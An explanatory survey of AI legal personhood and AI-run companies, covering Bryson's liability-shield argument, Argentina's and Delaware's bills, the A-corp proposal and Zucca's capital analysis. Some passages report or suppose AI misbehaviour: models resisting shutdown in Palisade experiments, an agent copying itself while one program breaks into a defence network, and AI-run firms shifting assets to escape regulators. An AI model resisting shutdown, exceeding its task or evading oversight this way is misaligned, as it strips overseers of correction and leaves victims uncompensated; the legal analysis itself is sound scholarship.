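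In *From Slaves to Synths?* (January 2026), Chesterman repeated his conclusion that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none must and at present all should refrain. He borrows the 2017 paper's example of a manufacturer who argues that a self-driving car should pay for the damage it causes, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. He would prefer lawmakers to require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for potential harm. However, he does not share the paper's "never". He would accept special corporate structures for AI systems if needed, provided that any limit on liability was transparent, and he thinks superintelligence might eventually force lawyers to reconsider the whole question.

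Alexander and colleagues raise a problem that the liability-shield argument leaves out. The law treats everything as either a legal person or an object, and when an object causes harm, courts look for a person who is responsible for it. The three authors think this may still work for today's disputes over liability and copyright, but they expect it to produce contradictory rulings as some AI systems become more autonomous and humanlike. People may want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or set it free, which they can't do if it is legally an object.

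They also warn that debates about AI often confuse artificial persons, which organise relations between people who already exist, with natural persons, whom the law recognises because of what they are. They call the recognition of a natural person "legal identity". The liability-shield argument is about artificial persons. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant treated whether a robot deserves recognition because of its nature as a separate, moral question.

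The examples of marriage and inheritance do not yet show much strain on the law. A registrar can refuse to marry someone to a robot without contradiction, just as she can refuse to marry someone to a car. The difficulty would become serious if one country's officials or courts recognised such a marriage and another's did not. Even then, a country could change its marriage law without allowing robots to be held liable for damages in place of their owners.

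### Whether penalties could deter an AI system

"Of, for, and by the people" (2017) warned mainly that humans would use robots to avoid liability. In 2018 Bryson based her case instead on the claim that legal penalties cannot work on the robot itself. She holds that the law exists mostly to deter wrongdoing and only secondarily to compensate victims. Her example is the large sum an American jury awarded to a woman burned by McDonald's coffee. Bryson argues that the award was meant to make the company serve cooler coffee, and that a smaller sum would not have done so.

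Fines and prison deter humans because we have a deep aversion to isolation and to losing power. Bryson doubts that engineers could build anything similar into a machine made of separate modules. She imagines a device with a bomb that destroys it after five minutes alone, which is worse than anything loneliness does to a human in that time. But if the device were a smartphone, its alarm clock and address book would have no awareness of the danger and no aversion to it. She concludes that the person who chooses to let an AI system operate autonomously must be the one to pay the fine or go to prison.

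The smartphone example shows that a penalty cannot motivate a device with no goals, but it is less persuasive about AI agents, which do pursue goals. According to the essay in AI Frontiers, such an agent would need money and computing power to achieve its goals. A court that could take these away would give the agent a reason to obey the law, whether or not it could feel fear. The essay concedes that nobody yet knows whether legal incentives would change an AI system's behaviour. Chesterman had suggested in 2020 that a fine would work only on a system programmed to maximise economic gain without regard for the criminal law itself.

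The 2017 warning could be true even if Bryson's claim about deterrence is false. Suppose the lifting robot in the nursing home cared about its money and took more care after every fine. The home could still use it as a liability shield by leaving it with too little money to pay a badly injured patient. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Conversely, if no penalty could influence the robot but the law made the home pay for every injury, the home could not use the robot to avoid liability and would have good reason to supervise it. Evidence that AI agents respond to incentives would therefore answer Bryson's later argument but not the original one.

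Bryson also objects that electronic personhood would give companies a motive to replace their employees with machines if it let them cap their legal and tax liabilities at the cost of setting up an artificial person. In May 2026, Bryson added in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* that anything a manufacturer can quickly copy would become "just a vector of power for capital" if the law gave it responsibility.

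She does not develop the point, but it clearly applies to liability. A company could divide its business among a thousand robots, each a separate person with a small account, so that no victim could reach more than a thousandth of the money. The danger to democracy would be greater if robots could vote, because a company could then manufacture voters. According to the essay in AI Frontiers, the risk depends on which rights the law grants. If legislators withheld the vote and required adequate insurance for each robot, a company could not gain political power or escape its debts by copying robots. Without such insurance, the danger is real but not unique to AI, since a company can already divide its business among any number of subsidiaries.

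## Companies run by AI, from a 2016 legal theory to the bills of 2026

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff, as Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Luna is not a legal person. A customer who slipped on a wet floor would sue the business, which owns the property and would owe any damages no matter who makes its decisions.

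State bans on AI personhood do not prevent this arrangement because, as Markovic (2026) points out in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, an AI-run company would be an ordinary company run by software. It could still allow both abuses that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared from synthetic persons. People could use it to avoid paying for harm, and if it had no human behind it, it could do harm that nobody would be held responsible for.

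### Bayern's argument

Delaware requires the directors of a corporation to be human beings, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026). The limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible. Its owners, called members, write most of its rules themselves in a contract called the operating agreement. In 2016 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that this freedom already lets an AI system control a legal person, without any new legislation:

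1. A human founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to act on the decisions of a particular program. In the words of *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the agreement gives legal effect to "the states of an algorithm". If the program's output is an order for ten tonnes of flour, the company has decided to buy flour.
3. She transfers money or other property to the company, so that the program has something to trade with.
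4. She withdraws, and the company carries on with no members at all.

The second step relies on a gap in the statutes. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) explains that they do not expressly require human agency to form an LLC. The fourth step is more doubtful because many American statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern's argument works only if the operating agreement can override that rule, and a judge might well decide that it cannot.

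The founder does not need the fourth step, leaving the company, to limit her liability, because every member of an LLC already has that protection. Her leaving is necessary only for abuse that involves no human at all. In 2018 another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, objected that such companies would let algorithms operate beyond regulators' effective reach. He wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses because he expected these companies to be useful mostly for crime.

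### Why an owner might skip a worthwhile precaution

A hypothetical example shows how limited liability affects safety. A company's activity has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A precaution that costs $40,000 a year would halve that chance and prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth taking.

The owner will compare the precaution's $40,000 cost with the reduction in her own expected loss. If she risks only the $1 million the company holds, the precaution saves her half of one per cent of that, or $5,000. She will therefore not take it, and the victims will bear the extra risk.

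| What the owner stands to lose in an accident | What the precaution saves her each year | Does she pay $40,000 for it? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (full liability) | $50,000 | Yes |
| $8 million | $40,000 | She breaks even |
| $1 million (limited liability) | $5,000 | No |

To restore her incentive, the law must raise her expected loss in an accident to $8 million. It could require the company to hold that much. It could also rely on courts to pierce the corporate veil, making her personally liable for the other $9 million of damages. Courts rarely do this, and they would have to do it in about 78% of cases, since $1 million plus seven-ninths of $9 million is $8 million. Compulsory insurance for the full $10 million would also work if the insurer could check whether she had taken the precaution and set the premium accordingly.

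Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and the arithmetic is the same with or without AI. But a human who runs a dangerous business may take the precaution because she fears being sued or imprisoned herself, even when the company has no financial reason to take it. As Markovic explains, an AI-run company would compare only the expected profit with the expected fine.

A California law in force since 1 January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm on its own. The law would rule out Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. It does little about the problem in the example, because the owner does not need to blame the AI system when company law already makes the debt the company's and not hers.

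### Argentina's bill

President Javier Milei's government wants to add AI-run companies to Argentina's General Companies Act. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, sponsored the bill, which was before Congress by 8 June 2026. It would allow an "automated company" that operates through algorithms or AI and needs no employees for its daily business. The lawyer Pablo Serdán told Pollio (2026, *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create ‘non-human companies’*) that an AI agent could in effect have a limited-liability company to itself, "without requiring a human behind it", which would make human shareholders optional.

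Under the bill, such a company must identify itself as AI-run in its articles of incorporation. It is liable with its assets "for damages caused by their autonomous algorithmic systems or artificial intelligence agents". The company therefore cannot deny responsibility for its software, but a victim's compensation is limited to the company's assets. Serdán mainly objects that the victim would bear the rest of the loss, $9 million in the invented example. He also complains that the bill protects the company's code from inspection unless a court orders otherwise, so victims would have to sue before they could find out what had gone wrong.

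Serdán adds that Argentine law holds individuals, not companies, responsible for crimes, and that an automated company would have no human officials to prosecute. His first claim is too broad, because a 2017 law makes companies criminally liable for bribery and some related offences. But a company cannot go to prison, so his concern about punishment is still valid.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari also criticised the plan, and Milei answered him on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026). Milei argues that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, the case for giving them legal personality is stronger, because victims need assets to claim against. He would rather have a company to sue "than no protection at all".

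The right comparison is with a victim who has no company to sue. She would usually have a claim against whoever put the AI system to work, and could collect from everything that person owned. A separate company helps her only if it holds more than its owner would otherwise have had to pay, or if she could never have found the owner.

Milei's other argument is better. Harari had said that an AI cannot go to prison and that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its death. Milei replies that an AI with so much at stake should be more careful than a human executive. The invented example gives this some support, because an AI system that valued the company's survival at $8 million or more would pay for the precaution even though the company held only $1 million.

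But bankruptcy is a poor substitute for death if the same system also runs other companies. In experiments that Palisade Research published in July 2025, some AI models resisted being shut down, and they resisted more when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. *How to Count AIs* interprets this as suggesting that at least some models care about their copies. The tests used older models in artificial settings, so they are weak evidence about how a system would manage a company, but they give a reason to doubt that it would treat the bankruptcy of one company among many as fatal.

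As drafted, the Argentine plan leaves both abuses possible. It requires no human behind the company, and making the company liable with its assets protects victims only if another rule ensures that those assets are sufficient. The plan does not appear to have become law. In December, Markovic still described the new type of company as a proposal by Milei.

### Delaware's draft

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered, plans to test a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez announced the plan in July 2026 with John Nay, whose company Norm AI encodes laws and regulations into AI systems. The draft bill, dated 2 June, is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would create the AIC inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a committee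 can exempt participants from particular rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test at most 24.

The draft guards fairly well against companies with nobody behind them. An AIC must always have exactly one member. If it has none, it dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change that, which rules out Bayern's fourth step. One AIC cannot own another. The member must swear that it can terminate the AI agent when the trial ends or the state suspends it. A registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware must accept lawsuits and forward them to a human named by the member. The draft also presumes that an AI agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, so a victim does not have to prove that intent.

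It is harder to tell whether the owner could use an AIC to avoid paying for harm. An AIC must be "adequately capitalized", a test with five parts. It must:

- be able to continue in business;
- have enough capital for the business it does;
- be able to pay its debts on time;
- own more than its liabilities plus a minimum sum, which the Secretary of State would set;
- hold at least that minimum in cash or securities that it can quickly sell.

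Under section 81-303, the member does not owe the AIC's debts merely because it is the member. A victim can argue that the AIC was only the member's instrument or agent, but only if the AIC lacked adequate capital when it caused the harm. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* (2026) reports that a member who fails to provide enough capital loses its protection. This overstates the rule, because the victim still has to win that argument.

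Three exceptions apply however much money the AIC has. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud, or for a violation of law that it knew or should have known about. It is liable if it let the AIC do business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. It also remains liable under other laws for its own conduct, which could include carelessly choosing an unsafe AI agent.

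The duty to add capital could matter more than any of these exceptions. The member must keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million causes $10 million of harm, so that it owes more than it owns and fails the test. Read literally, the draft obliges the member to put in at least another $9 million, and the victim, as a creditor, can enforce this. The member would then have a strong reason to pay for the $40,000 precaution.

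A court might not read the draft literally, because section 81-303 also protects the member from owing the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The member can also dissolve the AIC at any time, and victims can then reach only the company's remaining assets and whatever it paid the member after dissolution. A judge could rely on either rule to limit the duty to ordinary business losses, which would leave most of the liability shield intact. Legislators could settle the matter with one sentence, and should do so before any AIC injures someone.

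Even the literal reading helps a victim only if the member has money. During the trial the member must be a company or other entity, which may have limited liability of its own. When it applies, the member must prove that it has adequate capital, but the draft does not expressly require it to keep that capital afterwards.

The trial limits who is exposed to these gaps. An AIC may test its product only with other entities, not individual consumers, and must tell those entities beforehand that it and its owner have "the protections or liability shields" of the new law. They can then ask the owner for a guarantee before they sign, as the Tin Council's bankers could, but a pedestrian hit by an AIC's delivery robot has no such opportunity.

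Law professors have doubts about the plan. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that there was "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm such companies could do. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. The draft partly supports her claim, but the duty to add capital conflicts with section 81-303, so where liability falls is still undefined.

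Markovic reports that the proposal has cleared a legislative subcommittee, but according to Quinn, nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly as of 19 November. Lawmakers expect to consider it in January 2027, and it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. Delaware Public Media reported in October that a congressional oversight committee had questioned the state's work on it.

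### The Algorithmic Corporation

Both bills assume that a victim knows which company's AI system harmed her. Arbel and colleagues think identifying the system will often be the hard part. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent to speed up her home internet. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself and consults programs from several other companies, one of which breaks into a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs involved no longer exist by the time the FBI arrives.

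Their solution is the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate, and nothing an AI system did in the A-corp's name would have legal effect without that certificate. The owners would have to disclose their identity, and a sale would take effect only once it was on a public record. A victim could thus trace any certified act to a human, who would be responsible for harm he or she could reasonably have prevented.

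Arbel and colleagues argue that holding owners liable is not enough, because owners cannot foresee or monitor everything their agents do. They compare liability for owners alone to a legal system in which only Walmart would be liable if one of its employees committed murder. They expect AI systems to obey the law to protect their resources, a prediction also made in the AI Frontiers essay. They add that badly managed A-corps would run out of money and computing power and disappear.

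The proposal deals directly with the danger of a company that has no human behind it. It does less about owners who underfund their companies, and competition may not correct the problem. In the invented example, half of the companies that skipped the precaution would still be accident-free after 69 years. Each would save $40,000 a year, or 4% of its capital, and could undercut more careful rivals. Competition would then drive out the careful companies first. *How to Count AIs* leaves the full list of an A-corp's powers to later policy, so a legislature could add capital requirements or make the owners liable without limit.

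### Cheap copies and shared defects

Capital requirements may fail too, according to a November 2026 paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). He points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them, as a company could with Bryson's copied robots. Ten companies with $1 million each have the same total capital as one with $10 million, but only the larger company could pay in full for the accident in the example.

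Zucca's second concern is that many entities will run on the same AI model. If a hundred companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of a $10 million accident, they will have about one accident a year in total, and an insurer can cover it by charging each company about $100,000 a year. If the danger comes from a single defect in the model they share, most years will have no accidents, but then all hundred companies may have one at once, at a total cost of $1 billion. The average annual cost is the same, but an insurer that had planned for one accident a year could not pay.

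Only the developer of the model can fix such a defect, yet Zucca finds that under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm. He calculates that they would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using the model cannot pay, or the full harm if nobody can observe how much work they put into safety. He also criticises a standard from insurance regulation that requires enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. A shared failure with a yearly chance of 0.4% could fall outside that standard, so making it rarer would not reduce the capital a company must hold.

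Limited liability for AI entities could still be compatible with proper care, Zucca concludes, on three conditions:

1. The law adds together the liability of all entities under common control.
2. Developers are liable for defects in their models and hold capital to pay for them.
3. Regulators judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

Delaware's draft does not fully meet any of these conditions. It tests each AIC's capital separately and leaves the developer's liability to existing law. It does not cap the number of AICs that one member may own, although the member must apply separately for each product it wants to test. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to the second condition, because it covers defective AI software, but it does not make developers hold capital. Zucca's conditions are the most complete answer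 to owners who avoid paying for harm. They help less with a company that has no human behind it, because combining liability across a group works only if someone solvent controls the group.

### *The Rights Monster*

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose AI-run companies altogether, calling them "machine corporations", and name Delaware's plan as a danger. Markovic recounts their main scenario, in which thousands of these companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files lawsuits, moves the assets to sister companies and founds new ones to hold them. Unlike Zucca's owner, who splits a business once to save money, these companies would keep splitting for as long as anyone pursued them.

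Hoel adds in his summary, *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026), that an AI system running a company "inherits" the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. Those rights still belong to the company, though, and a legislature can decide who exercises them. WHYY reported that Delaware's AI agents could file lawsuits, but under section 81-702 of the draft only the member, who owns the company, may sue to enforce an AIC's rights, so the company could not flood the courts unless its owner agreed. The draft has no similar rule on political spending, so Hoel's concern is stronger there.

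Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also want a national register of every AI agent and the person who supervises it, and they would forbid AI systems to reason in forms that humans cannot follow. Delaware's draft does not meet the first requirement, because the human who represents the member does not have to control the AI agent.

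Human control would put a person behind a company that otherwise has none, and would restore the threat of prison. It would not by itself compensate victims, since the responsible human may have far less than $10 million. Hoel and Aguirre concede that they do not yet know how to stop people from taking money to pose as the human in charge. An owner could hire someone with no savings for the role, leaving the victim again with a claim that the defendant could not pay.
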